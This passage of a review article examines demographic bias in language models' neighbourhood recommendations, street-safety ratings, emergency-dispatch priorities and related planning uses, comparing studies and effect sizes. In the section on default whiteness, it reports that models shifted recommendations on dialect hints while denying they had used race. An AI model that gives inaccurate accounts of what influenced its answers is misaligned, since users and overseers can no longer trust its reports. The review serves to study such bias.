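Here z is the number of standard deviations a neighbourhood is above or below average. A neighbourhood one standard deviation better than average on all seven measures scores 7. Samad and colleagues used the same measures, and their scores for Chicago zip codes run from −11.6 to 8.55.

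The index counts high rent as an advantage, so recommending a cheaper neighbourhood lowers the score even when it suits the user. Some of the gap for voucher holders could therefore reflect sensible advice about what they can afford. The index also has no direct measure of schools, crime or transport. It is more useful for comparing two users who differ only in race, because race alone does not justify assuming a smaller budget.

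### How large the gap is

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 16 other models, with Black and white users only. Each prompt listed 20 neighbourhoods in one of the ten cities and asked for five recommendations. For half of the models, the table shows the average index of the neighbourhoods suggested to white users minus the average for those suggested to Black users.

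| Model | Gap in opportunity index |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.50 |

All the models except the smallest clearly favoured white users. A gap of 2.5 is equivalent to about a third of a standard deviation on each of the seven measures. Every prompt in the test specified a race, so the results can't show whether the models suggested worse places to Black users or better places to white ones.

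Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to have larger housing gaps, possibly because the smallest have too little information about the neighbourhoods to match them to anyone. Jung and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire on racist attitudes. Models with larger housing gaps tended to score as less racist, so a model's answers to such questions are a poor guide to the advice it gives.

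### The answer when the user states no race

Liu and colleagues also found "default whiteness", meaning that users who don't mention their race get much the same answer as white users. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, measured this in seven models, using requests for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some simulated users stated their race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black", some hinted at it through dialect or cultural references, and some gave no sign of it. The researchers then asked each model whether race had influenced its answer.

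The table shows GPT-4o's results. Each figure is the average share of residents in the suggested neighbourhoods who belonged to the user's own group.

| User | No sign of race | Model denied using race | Model admitted using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.2% | 39.3% | – |
| Black | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Hispanic | 35.2% | 38.3% | 49.0% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 11.9% | 18.5% |

White users got neighbourhoods with almost the same white share whether or not they revealed their race. For Black users, the Black share nearly tripled when GPT-4o reported using race. Models usually reported this when non-white users had stated their race, but seldom when they had only hinted at it, so the middle column mostly shows the effect of hints. That effect was small, but it occurred even though these users had not asked for it and the models reported that they had not used race.

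The neighbourhoods suggested by default were 39% white and 35% Hispanic, so the default answer is not overwhelmingly white. It also doesn't prove that the model assumes the user is white, because a model that recommends well-known, expensive districts to everyone would produce the same pattern if those districts have many white residents. Kantharuban and colleagues point out that white users still get an answer that suits their group without mentioning race, while other users have to reveal theirs.

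### The same wishes, different neighbourhoods

Samad and colleagues, from the National Fair Housing Alliance, tested whether buyers of different races who want the same things get the same suggestions. They told seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to act as an estate agent in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. Each model recommended five zip codes to a buyer who was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. They then correlated how often the model recommended each zip code with the share of residents there who were of the buyer's race.

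When the prompt gave no other details about the buyer, 18 of up to 84 correlations were significant, and 17 of those showed steering towards the buyer's own group. Chance alone would produce about four significant correlations, in both directions.

The measure has weaknesses. The strongest correlation, 0.90 for Black buyers in Los Angeles with Mistral Large, has a p-value of 0.002, which implies that it covers only about eight zip codes. The calculation probably included only places the model had named at least once. If so, a model that named only zip codes where most residents are Black, each equally often, would have a correlation near zero despite heavy steering. The correlation can also be high without steering. For example, it will be high for white buyers if a model sends everyone to the same white areas.

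Adding the buyer's preferences raised the number of significant correlations to 25, but eight of them were now negative, including five for Hispanic buyers. Samad and colleagues conclude that steering arises when a model interprets what a preference means for someone of a particular race. Some of the increase may come from more data, since their totals imply 80 runs per buyer and city with preferences and 20 without.

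The clearest example is from Chicago. When buyers with two small children wanted a quiet, safe area with good schools, parks and a sense of community, GPT-4o and Claude directed Black buyers to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, often with low opportunity scores, and other buyers mainly to the North Side. When buyers instead wanted to stay within a budget and commute at most 30 minutes, a limit less open to interpretation than "community", the models mostly did not steer them, except in Houston.

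### What a stated identity can justify

Someone who tells a chatbot that they are Black may want the answer to reflect that. They may be looking for a particular kind of church, or for neighbours who won't treat them as an outsider. Giving everyone the same neighbourhoods would serve this user badly. But another user may mention race only as background, and a model that tailors its answer to that user's race is inferring their preferences from it.

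One way to tell tailoring from steering is to vary the user's needs and identity separately. Suppose a Muslim user wants to live within walking distance of a mosque, and so does a non-Muslim user who works at one. If their other requirements match, they should get the same list of neighbourhoods. If the neighbourhoods on the Muslim user's list have worse schools, the wish to live near a mosque can't be the reason. Two Muslim users can reasonably get different lists if only one wants to be near a mosque.

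By this standard, recommendations can differ in distance to places of worship because of a religious need, in number of bedrooms because of family status, and in maximum rent because of a voucher. None of these reasons justifies ignoring the user's other requirements or leaving out suitable areas because the residents are of a different race from the user.

Bias is hardest to judge when meeting a home-seeker's request lowers the opportunity score. In a segregated city, neighbourhoods with large Black communities may have lower average scores, so a model that grants a request for such a community can recommend lower-scoring neighbourhoods without stereotyping. A fair test compares its recommendations with other neighbourhoods that meet the request. If ten of them have scores from −6 to 4 and the model suggests only those below zero, the request doesn't explain its choice.

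Models can also suggest too narrow a range of neighbourhoods. Kantharuban and colleagues reported that when Black users stated their race, Llama 3.1 70B suggested neighbourhoods containing 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's suggestions covered more than half.

Some differences cannot be justified in this way. When requests differed only in dialect, the models tended to tell Black users that neighbourhoods were accessible by bus and subway, and Asian users that they were accessible by car. All of these users had the same transport requirements, and none had mentioned race.

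The Pennsylvania Gazette describes another case, from an informal test by Elizabeth Delmelle, a planning researcher. ChatGPT advised against most of Kensington, in Philadelphia, for a family with small children. Delmelle then said that the family was a friend's and was Black, and asked whether this changed the advice. ChatGPT now described Kensington as a good option. This was a single conversation, and the question invited a different answer. But even if the family wanted to live in a Black community, that could not justify the reversal, because whatever made Kensington unsuitable for small children applied to Black children too.

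Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a model should at least disclose when a user's identity has affected its recommendations. It would often be better for the model to ask about the user's preferences first, so it doesn't have to guess. For example, a user who has mentioned their religion can easily say whether they want to live near a place of worship.

### Models of 2026 and property platforms

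The gap between Black and white users persisted in 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the main test of 2026 models found almost no effect of identity. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 choose from 120 real listings to recommend homes to 150 invented renters in New York, each with a budget, a required number of bedrooms and a maximum commute.

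Lo varied the renter's identity through cues such as names and mentions of a voucher. Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. The exception was in the user's favour, as mentioning a voucher brought Claude's suggestions $27.60 a month closer to the cheapest suitable rents. Another 105 comparisons, which covered the census characteristics of the recommended areas, also showed no difference.

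Home-seekers of different backgrounds received equal treatment, but the advice was often poor. For 39% of the recommendations, the same pool contained a home that was cheaper, had a shorter commute and had at least as many bedrooms.

Lo warns that the result applies to choosing from a fixed list, not to open-ended questions about where to live. But the fixed list can't fully explain the lack of bias, because the models Jung and colleagues tested also chose from one. Lo's renters had detailed requirements, which may have reduced the influence of stereotypes, and the newer models may behave differently. Running the older prompts on 2026 models would help separate these explanations.

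Property platforms have been adding their listings to chatbots since 2023. The property news outlet Inman (2023) reported that ChatGPT had identified mostly Jewish and mostly Black neighbourhoods for a broker and then supplied Redfin listings in them. Human agents are not allowed to do this. Zillow and Redfin quickly withdrew their first ChatGPT plug-ins after finding gaps in fair-housing compliance, according to Keenan.

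Zillow has since launched a new app inside ChatGPT. Zillow says that the app shouldn't answer requests for "predominantly Hispanic areas", and that a filter called the Fair Housing Classifier checks neighbourhood descriptions before users see them. Stevens (2025), testifying to Congress for the company, said that 15 property platforms, universities and other groups were already using the filter.

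Zillow says it tests the app continuously, but its account gives no results. The checks it describes apply to individual requests and descriptions, whereas steering is a difference between the answers two users get. Zillow says the app draws on relevant context from the conversation, which could include a user's race. If the app showed South Side homes to a Black family and North Side homes to a white family with the same needs, each answer could pass the filter.

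## Why some studies find large effects and others almost none

The share of streets that GPT-5.1 called unsafe was 22 percentage points higher when the stated observer was a woman rather than a man. The same change made no difference to Qwen3-VL 8B's average rating of urban photographs. The table compares these two studies with others that varied a person's demographics. They include *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is a retitled version of the regional study, and the Łódź study, *Assessing Greenspace Attractiveness with ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (Malekzadeh, Biernacka and colleagues, 2025).

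| Study and subject | Whose traits | Models | Answer | Effect | Real group members for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneduce and colleagues: street safety | Observer's gender, age or race | GPT-5.1, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, LLaVA 1.6 7B | Safe or Unsafe | Female persona 3.7 to 22.1 points above male | No |
| da Silva and colleagues: sentiment of urban photographs | Observer's gender, income, politics and personality together | Qwen3-VL 8B | Five-point scale | Gender 0.00 points, income 0.28 | No |
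| Zhao and colleagues: six street qualities | Observer's region | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 to 100 | 0.19 to 0.51 standard deviations | For some tests |
| Malekzadeh and colleagues: green spaces in Łódź | Observer's social profile | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Attractive or not | 1% to 4% of answers changed | Yes |
| Bollen and colleagues: Detroit streets | Observer's home city | GPT-4o | 1 to 10 | Lower ratings, similar order | Yes |
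| Nguyen and Lin: walking at night, by neighbourhood name | Residents' ethnicity | Seven text models | 1 to 10 | 0.18 to 2.30 points in Los Angeles | No |
| Jung and colleagues: where to live | Asker's race | 16 text models | Five neighbourhoods | Up to 3.21 index points in the models tabulated earlier | No |
| Lo: homes to rent | Asker's identity cues | GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, Claude Opus 5 | Choice from 120 listings | None in 47 of 48 comparisons | No |

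The safety and sentiment studies share no models, and they also differ in their question, photographs, number of traits and answer format. Any of these differences could explain why gender mattered in one study and not in the other.

### Percentage points and underlying shifts

Part of the difference comes from the units. Suppose a model places every scene on a scale of apparent danger, the scenes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the model answers Unsafe above some cut-off. A persona that makes every scene look a little more dangerous pushes some of them over the cut-off. If the unsafe rate rises from p₁ to p₂, the size of the push in standard deviations is

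shift = Φ⁻¹(p₂) − Φ⁻¹(p₁)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal scale that has a share p of cases below it. For GPT-5.1, the male persona's 24.5% corresponds to −0.69 and the female persona's 46.5% to −0.09, so the shift is 0.60.

| Model | Male persona | Female persona | Gap in points | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 8.9% | 12.6% | 3.7 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 23.7% | 31.2% | 7.6 | 0.23 |
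| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.7% | 43.3% | 16.6 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 46.5% | 22.1 | 0.60 |

Qwen's gap is twice LLaVA's in percentage points, but the underlying shifts are almost equal. Because LLaVA labels so few streets unsafe, few lie just below its cut-off, and a similar shift pushes fewer of them over it. The next table shows how many percentage points each shift would add at other starting rates.

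| Starting unsafe rate | Shift of 0.20 | Shift of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.4 points | +9.8 points |
| 10% | +4.0 | +14.8 |
| 25% | +6.8 | +22.0 |
| 50% | +7.9 | +22.6 |
| 90% | +3.1 | +7.0 |

The three sizes of LLaVA show this effect in real data. The gap between women and men was 3.7 points in the 7B model, 7.6 in the 13B and 3.3 in the 34B, which makes the 13B model look about twice as biased as the others. On the underlying scale, all three gaps are about 0.2.

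Starting rates explain only part of the variation between models, however, because GPT-5.1's shift is still three times LLaVA's. With GPT-5.1's shift of 0.60, LLaVA's unsafe rate for women would have been about 23% rather than 12.6%. The calculation works even less well for race, where the shift between LLaVA's White and Black personas is 0.87 in the 7B model, 2.60 in the 13B and 0.14 in the 34B.

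It may also be wrong to assume that a persona affects the judgement of every street equally. If it made every street look more dangerous by the same amount, the ranking of cities should stay much the same. Beneduce and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's neutral ranking of cities correlated at 0.94 with its ranking under the male persona, but at only 0.77 with that under the female one. The elderly persona raised the unsafe rate almost as much as the female persona did, yet its ranking correlated at 0.88 with the neutral one. The female persona therefore probably changed which streets looked unsafe as well as how many, although some cities have so few photographs that chance affects their ranks.

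Starting rates also cannot explain why gender made no difference to sentiment. If ratings were distributed roughly like Qwen3-VL's, a shift of 0.20 would change the average by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but the averages for men and women were equal to two decimal places. Those 50 photographs ranged from very negative to very positive, so the same shift might be a smaller fraction of their spread. Even a third of that shift, though, would have changed the average by 0.1.

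By the same calculation, the income gap of 0.28 points corresponds to a shift of nearly 0.2, about the size of the gender effect in LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. The sentiment study therefore found an income effect comparable to the smaller gender effects in the safety study.

### Fear of crime or general liking

Gender may affect a model's judgements more when the question is about safety. Women's fear of dark or empty streets is a familiar subject, and a model can easily connect it with a photograph. There is less reason for a model to predict that women will like a photograph more or less than men do. Income is more plausibly connected with general liking, since the photographs show things like new development and neglect.

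Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that the size of the effect depends on the question, because they asked the same models about the same photographs under the same personas. Averaged over the regional prompts, scores moved by 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations for safety and 0.14 to 0.22 for wealth, but only 0.07 to 0.11 for beauty. Asking about safety instead of beauty therefore roughly doubled the effect of the observer's region. However, they did not vary gender in these prompts, and a doubling is far too small to account for the difference between a 22-point effect and none.

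The Łódź result also fits this explanation. The models were asked about attractiveness, hardly ever mentioned safety, and changed few answers when given a resident's profile. But each place was paired only with the profile of the resident who had named it, so the study never compared a man's and a woman's profile on the same images.

### One trait or several

When a prompt says only that the observer is a woman, gender is the only observer trait the model can respond to. In the sentiment study, gender was one of four traits in the profile. Beneduce and colleagues also ran prompts that combined gender with age and race, so their results show how the gender effect changes when other traits are present. The last column gives the average gap over the 18 combinations of age and race.

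| Model | Gender gap, gender alone | Gender gap, with age and race |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 3.7 points | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 16.6 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.1 | 6.6 |

The gap fell by more than half in every model. A difference in starting rates doesn't explain the drop, at least for GPT-5.1, whose unsafe rate for men was about 25% in both tests. Its underlying shift fell from 0.60 to about 0.19. The combined prompts were run only once, and their rates pool all the photographs instead of averaging across cities, but neither difference is likely to explain such a large drop.

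This is the strongest single explanation for the conflict, because it reduces the gender effect while the question and the models stay the same. The wording may also contribute, because the gender-only prompt included an instruction to consider how someone of that gender would perceive the area, and the profiles in the sentiment study did not.

Extra traits do not remove every effect, though. Income still affected ratings in the sentiment study even with three other traits included, and three of the four safety models still showed a gender gap. It seems most likely that the extra traits weakened the effect of gender and that asking about sentiment weakened it further, because gender has little relevance to that question.

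### Answer format, model size and averaging

The answer format mainly determines how a shift appears in the results. A yes-or-no label hides any change that does not cross the cut-off and turns a small change near it into a complete reversal. The format does not by itself explain why some effects are large and others small. The models in Łódź had only two options, and their answers barely changed, while Zhao and colleagues found clear shifts on a scale from 0 to 100.

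Small models can also show a gender effect. LLaVA 7B has slightly fewer parameters than Qwen3-VL 8B, and it called more streets unsafe for women when the prompt gave only gender. The three LLaVA models also shifted similarly, which is further evidence against size as the main cause. However, Qwen3-VL is a newer generation than the Qwen model in the safety study, and its training may have reduced its response to gender. Testing this would require running both models on both tasks.

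Averaging is unlikely to have hidden a real effect in the sentiment study. It could have done so if, for example, a female persona raised the ratings of ten photographs and lowered those of ten others by the same amount, leaving the overall average unchanged. But in a follow-up, da Silva and colleagues compared the written justifications for each photograph separately, and two texts become less alike whichever way the opinion moves. In Qwen3-VL, justifications from personas of the same gender were only 0.002 more similar than those from personas of different genders, compared with a difference of 0.062 for income.

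The themes of the justifications also varied most with income and least with gender. In Qwen3-VL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is 0 for identical mixes of themes, was 0.026 between men and women and 0.311 between low and high incomes.

### Clear cases and ambiguous ones

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation, which nobody seems to have tested on street scenes. The researchers gave 11 models transcripts of invented emergency calls and asked how urgently the police should respond. The models chose from five levels, which the researchers numbered from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (an immediate specialised response).

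The calls came in 15 pairs, and the two calls in each pair differed in one detail. In the five pairs about religion, one version gave a person Islamic dress or a Muslim name and the other did not. In five more, one version described a suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. The last five changed whether someone was a man or a woman. With two languages and 30 repetitions, this produced 19,800 answers.

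Six pairs described violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a street fight. In these, the demographic detail changed the average level by only 0.015, ignoring direction. In the other nine, which included an abandoned bag and a man loitering near a monument, it changed the average level by 0.207. One model's answers to one pair, in one language, moved by at least half a level in 34 cases, all of them in these nine pairs.

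Some of this contrast comes from the prompt, which assigned the fourth level to violent crimes in progress. The models could apply that rule in the clear cases but had to use judgement in the rest. The researchers also seem to have divided the pairs after seeing the results, although dividing them by content is easy to defend.

The gender results suggest that the size of the effect depends on the question. When the caller had been followed home at night, the models gave women higher priority than men, by 0.27 levels in English and 0.37 in Mandarin Chinese. When one person was hitting another in the street, changing the gender made no difference for any model in either language.

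If street scenes work in the same way, a persona should have little effect on ratings of a burnt-out block or a tidy suburban road, and a larger effect on ratings of an empty but well-kept street at the edge of an industrial estate. The threshold calculation already predicts this pattern for labels, because a small shift in the score can change only the labels near the cut-off. Under this hypothesis, the shift itself is also larger when the picture is ambiguous, which can be detected only by comparing scores.

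The housing studies give this explanation some support. In tests by Samad and colleagues, models often steered buyers who wanted "a sense of community", but mostly did not steer those with a fixed budget and a maximum commute.

Which scenes are ambiguous may depend on the model, however. The sentiment study used 8 to 12 photographs for each of the five human ratings, so people had placed well over half of them in the three middle categories. Qwen3-VL nonetheless chose mostly extreme labels and usually repeated them. A test should therefore identify scenes that are ambiguous for the model as well as those on which people disagree.

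Opposite effects also appeared within the same category. The Muslim cue raised the priority of the abandoned bag by 0.39 levels in English and lowered the priority of the man at the monument by 0.23. The average of the two effects is only 0.08. A study that averages across different kinds of scene could miss such effects, though averaging does not seem to explain the gender result for sentiment.

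The comparison with streets is limited because Guey and colleagues used text rather than photographs and varied the people in the incident instead of an observer. The gender effect was also about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and the race effect about half as large, so results from English prompts about streets may not hold in other languages.

The average shift also varied by model, from 0.033 in Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 in DeepSeek V3.2. Model size was a poor predictor of sensitivity. ByteDance's UI-TARS 1.5, with 7 billion parameters, was more sensitive than Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, with 300 billion.

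### Patterns that recur

Although their effect sizes differ, the observer studies agree that the neutral answer is closer to the answers given under some personas than under others. In the safety study, labels under the male persona matched the neutral labels for 94% to 97% of photographs, depending on the model, compared with 74% to 94% under the female persona.

Among the seven regions, the combined region of Europe and Northern America produced the descriptions closest to neutral. When Zhao and colleagues divided the world into 20 regions, scores shifted least for Australia and New Zealand, Northern America, and Western Europe. Oceania as a whole may have produced descriptions so far from neutral because it also includes the Pacific islands. The 20-region results make a Western default somewhat more plausible, but the Western labels may change the answers least for some other reason.

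Personas also tend to change the level of the ratings more than their order. The average correlation between a persona's ranking of cities and the neutral ranking was 0.93 in Gemini, 0.94 in Qwen and 0.90 in GPT-5.1. It was 0.74 in LLaVA, partly because that model rated so few streets unsafe that many cities tied. In Detroit, telling GPT-4o that it lived in the city lowered its ratings but barely changed their correlation with residents' ratings.

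Personas rarely bring the answers closer to those of real people. The profiles in Łódź made almost no difference to agreement with residents, and a British persona brought descriptions at most 3% closer to those of British volunteers. In the sentiment study, the model matched human raters at least as well without a persona. The main exception was the night-time safety ratings in Detroit, where personas improved the match, probably by chance.

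### The experiment that would settle it

One experiment could separate the main explanations by showing the same models the same photographs and independently varying four things: whether the observer is a man or a woman, whether the prompt gives other traits, whether it asks about safety or liking, and whether the answer is a label or a score. That makes 16 prompts per photograph. With 400 photographs and five repetitions, each model would give 32,000 answers, about half as many as Qwen3-VL gave in the sentiment study.

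If the gender gap depends on the question asked, it should appear for safety and not for liking, whatever else the prompt contains. If it depends on the extra traits, adding them should shrink the gap for both questions. Including clear and ambiguous scenes would also test the idea from the dispatch audit.

To find out which prompt gives the right answer, men and women would also have to rate the photographs, one at a time instead of in pairs. A common rule is that each group needs 16/d² people, where d is the expected gap in standard deviations. Detecting a gap of 0.2 would take about 400 men and 400 women if each rated one photograph.

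The models would also need to be newer. The newest in the observer studies are GPT-5.2 and the small Gemma 4. The newest in the tests of residents' ethnicity is DeepSeek V4, and the newest in the tests of askers' identities are GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but all of these tests used text. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models, which are among the strongest available in December 2026. Gender effects in GPT-5.1 are a reason to test its successors, but they don't show whether the effects in those models are larger, smaller or absent.

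## What these biases mean for planning decisions

Changing the observer named in a prompt matters to a planner only if it changes where money, inspectors or pedestrians go. Whether it does depends on both the bias and the rule that turns ratings into a decision.

One reason to use models is that surveys need so many human ratings. At 28 ratings per photograph, the number used in Detroit, a survey of 10,000 street-view images would need 280,000. A model can rate all the images, and rate new ones when the streets change. Beneduce and colleagues add that surveys often cover only a planned development or one time of day.

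### Redlining in Phoenix

In the 1930s, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US federal agency, graded neighbourhoods for lenders and marked the lowest grade in red as "hazardous". These areas tended to have more minority residents. Lenders denied mortgages there, and decades of low investment followed.

*From Pixels to Urban Policy-Intelligence* (Howell, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could detect the lasting effects of redlining in 19,480 street-view images of the Phoenix area. The researchers prompted the model to describe the housing, upkeep, infrastructure and vegetation in each image, then prompted it again to estimate local poverty and tree cover from that description. They averaged five runs per image, then averaged the images within each of 1,145 small census areas. The table shows how much poorer redlined areas were than comparable ones, in standard deviations.

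| Source of the poverty figures | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Official census survey | 0.64 | 0.56–0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Image model that counts pixels by type | 0.23 | 0.09–0.35 |

GPT-4o's estimate did not differ significantly from the official one, while the older type of image model missed most of the gap. Howell and colleagues conclude that models like GPT-4o are ready for use as policy tools, but call for tests in other settings.

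The result is an average over many areas. GPT-4o's estimates accounted for 60% of the variation in official poverty rates, so they could be far from the official rate in any one neighbourhood. The researchers also standardised every measure, which gave them all the same spread. If GPT-4o had put poverty between 15% and 25% in areas where it really ran from 5% to 45%, standardising would have hidden the error. That error would affect any grants a city gave out according to the raw estimates.

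### What public bodies already do

Several American state and local governments already use cameras and image software to find physical defects. San Jose, California, mounted cameras on its street sweepers, and city staff confirmed that the system identified potholes correctly 97% of the time (Fortune, 2025). Hawaii was giving away 1,000 dashboard cameras to check guardrails, signs and road markings. Huntsville, Alabama, was due to vote in July 2025 on cameras for its garbage trucks, and promised no automatic fines (Axios, *Huntsville eyes AI, truck cameras to fight blight*, 2025). Fresno City Council's *A Presentation by Placemetry regarding using artificial intelligence to analyze street-level imagery* (2026) lists a July workshop on similar software.

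The persona results have little bearing on these uses, because whether a road has a pothole doesn't depend on who is looking. Dallas has moved closer to rating places. In December 2025 its council approved cameras on the trucks that collect brush and bulky rubbish, for an estimated $2.56 million over three years. The software scans for debris and illegal dumping so that inspectors can focus on the worst places, according to the City of Dallas' *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (2025). Testing began in April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations* (2026).

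The software gives each flagged property a "blight score" from 1 to 4, which helps determine what staff look at first. It had flagged more than 21,000 properties by 1 September, according to *Dallas AI blight score* (Popular AI, 2026), which draws on reporting by the local station NBC 5. By then, staff had reviewed detections and sent about 1,800 courtesy notices. By 18 September, the totals were almost 4,000 notices and 57 citations (Brown, 2026, *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices*).

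NBC 5 also found that the citations went disproportionately to homeowners who may not be able to afford repairs (Corning, 2026, *New investigation finds Dallas AI code enforcement cameras may target low-income neighborhoods*). This doesn't show that the software is biased. Poorer owners may have more unrepaired damage, or less chance of fixing it before a notice turns into a citation, and with only 57 citations, chance may explain some of the disparity. Staff review is still only a partial safeguard, because reviewers can reject false alarms but never see the properties that the software failed to flag.

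### Streets to repair or light

If a city funds work on every street that falls below a fixed cut-off, a persona that changes the model's judgements also changes the budget. Suppose a city with 1,000 streets decides to improve the lighting on every street that GPT-5.1 calls unsafe. At the average rates Beneduce and colleagues measured, the list would contain 245 streets if the prompt described a man and 465 if it described a woman. At £10,000 a street, the longer list would cost £2.2 million more.

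A city with a fixed budget for 200 streets can't use the labels Safe and Unsafe to choose which 200 of the 245 or 465 streets to spend it on. It needs scores that rank the streets, and no one has shown how much a persona changes the ranking within one city.

City rankings change less than the number of streets rated unsafe. Judging by the correlations between GPT-5.1's rankings, a city typically moves five or six places from its neutral rank under the male persona and about 11 under the female one. The prompt could therefore affect which cities qualify for a national fund for the ten worst.

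Compression affects these decisions even without a persona. Suppose 30% of streets are labelled unsafe in one city and 70% in another of the same size. GPT-5.1's slope of 0.53 would shrink the 40-point gap to about 21 points (0.53 × 40). The model also calls few streets unsafe overall, so its rates for the two cities would be roughly 8% and 29%.

| Rule | Better city | Worse city |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per unsafe street, using the labels | 30 streets per 100 | 70 streets per 100 |
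| Fixed sum per unsafe street, using the model | 8 per 100 | 29 per 100 |
| Fixed pot shared in proportion, using the labels | 30% of the money | 70% |
| Fixed pot shared in proportion, using the model | 22% | 78% |

If the government pays for each unsafe street, both cities lose funding and the worse one loses more. If it divides a fixed budget in proportion to their rates of unsafe streets, the worse city gains. So knowing that a model understates differences is not enough to tell which city would lose funding.

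Beneduce and colleagues point out that noise in the reference figures also flattens a slope, so the real compression could be milder than 0.53 suggests.

Old photographs can also distort a repair list. *Street View for Whom?* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared the age of Google's street-view images with census data in Atlanta, Chicago, Detroit and Seattle. Images tended to be older in wealthier, suburban areas and newer in dense areas with more minority residents, except in Detroit, where most of the links were weak. In Seattle, image age had a correlation of 0.28 with income. A model using these images would tend to miss both recent damage and recent repairs in the suburbs. Cameras on a city's own vehicles avoid this problem if the vehicles visit every street equally often.

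### Walking routes that avoid unsafe-looking streets

A route planner can consider perceived safety as well as distance. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues used 654,115 images to build a research system that does this for Manchester and Huddersfield, in northern England (*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, 2026). They argue that recorded crime is a poor basis for such routes, partly because violence against women and girls often goes unreported.

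A vision-language model first describes each image in words. Another program uses the description to put the place in a low, neutral or high risk class, so a resident can read the text behind a street's score and dispute it. The router then multiplies the length of each stretch of street by

w = 1 + s

where s is the average risk of the images nearby, counting low as 0, neutral as 1 and high as 2. A 300-metre high-risk street counts as 900 metres, so the router will avoid it if there is a low-risk alternative shorter than 900 metres.

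On walks of 3 to 6 kilometres in Manchester, the median detour was 2.7%, and it put about 13% more of the route on low-risk streets. In Huddersfield, where most streets were already classed as low-risk, a detour of 1.4% put about 4% more of the route on them. On walks under a kilometre, the median change was zero in both places.

These figures are based only on which places the model classed as low-risk. To check the classes against people's views, the researchers showed volunteers 494 images of Huddersfield and collected 3,669 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how safe they would feel there. The correlation between the classes and the ratings was 0.26. Volunteers disagreed so much that even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.74. Low-risk places averaged 3.38, neutral ones 3.00 and high-risk ones 2.94. The router counts a high-risk street 50% more heavily against a route than a neutral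 one, although volunteers rated the two almost equally safe.

A version that scored 44% higher on the test images did no better with the volunteers, at 0.25. The system had learned its risk classes from only 49 labelled images, taken in another country. A council that chooses products by benchmark score could easily pay more for one that works no better on its own streets.

Participants who identified as women or girls gave lower ratings than the others in all three classes, but the router gives everyone the same route. With this formula, tailoring a woman's route by having the model answer as a woman could make the route less cautious. Suppose the persona moves every low-risk street to neutral and every neutral one to high, while high-risk streets stay where they are because there is no higher class. The 300-metre street still counts as 900 metres, but the alternative that was low-risk now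 counts double. The router will choose the alternative only if it is shorter than 450 metres, whereas the limit was previously 900.

Parkinson and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If many people follow such routes, the avoided streets lose pedestrians and some of the natural surveillance that makes a street feel safe. The router could therefore lower the next set of ratings. If the ratings also contain a penalty like the one Nguyen and Lin found for Hispanic neighbourhoods in Los Angeles, shops in those neighbourhoods would lose passing trade because of a stereotype. The researchers suggest using the scores to find streets that need improvement, not only to help people avoid them.

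### Simulated residents in a consultation

A council could also ask a model to answer as hundreds of residents before changing a street. *Robots in the City* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether robots make streets feel safer, shows what can go wrong. The researchers used an image generator to put a delivery robot, a humanoid robot or no robot into three Seoul street scenes, by day and at night. Two models, each answering as 500 personas, and 25 people chose the safer image in each pair. The people and the models read the same descriptions of what the robots do.

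The table shows how often each group chose the first option. The personas match the people in gender and age group.

| Choice | People | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 59% | 53% | 48% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 28% | 13% | 37% |
| Humanoid over delivery robot | 24% | 4% | 7% |

People accept robots more readily at night, and both models reproduced this pattern, but Gemma exaggerated it. The share of people who preferred a humanoid to an empty street rose from 19% by day to 37% at night, while the share of Gemma's personas who did so rose from 8% to 65%. A council that relied on Gemma's personas to decide whether to allow humanoid patrols after dark would see majority support that did not exist among the people surveyed.

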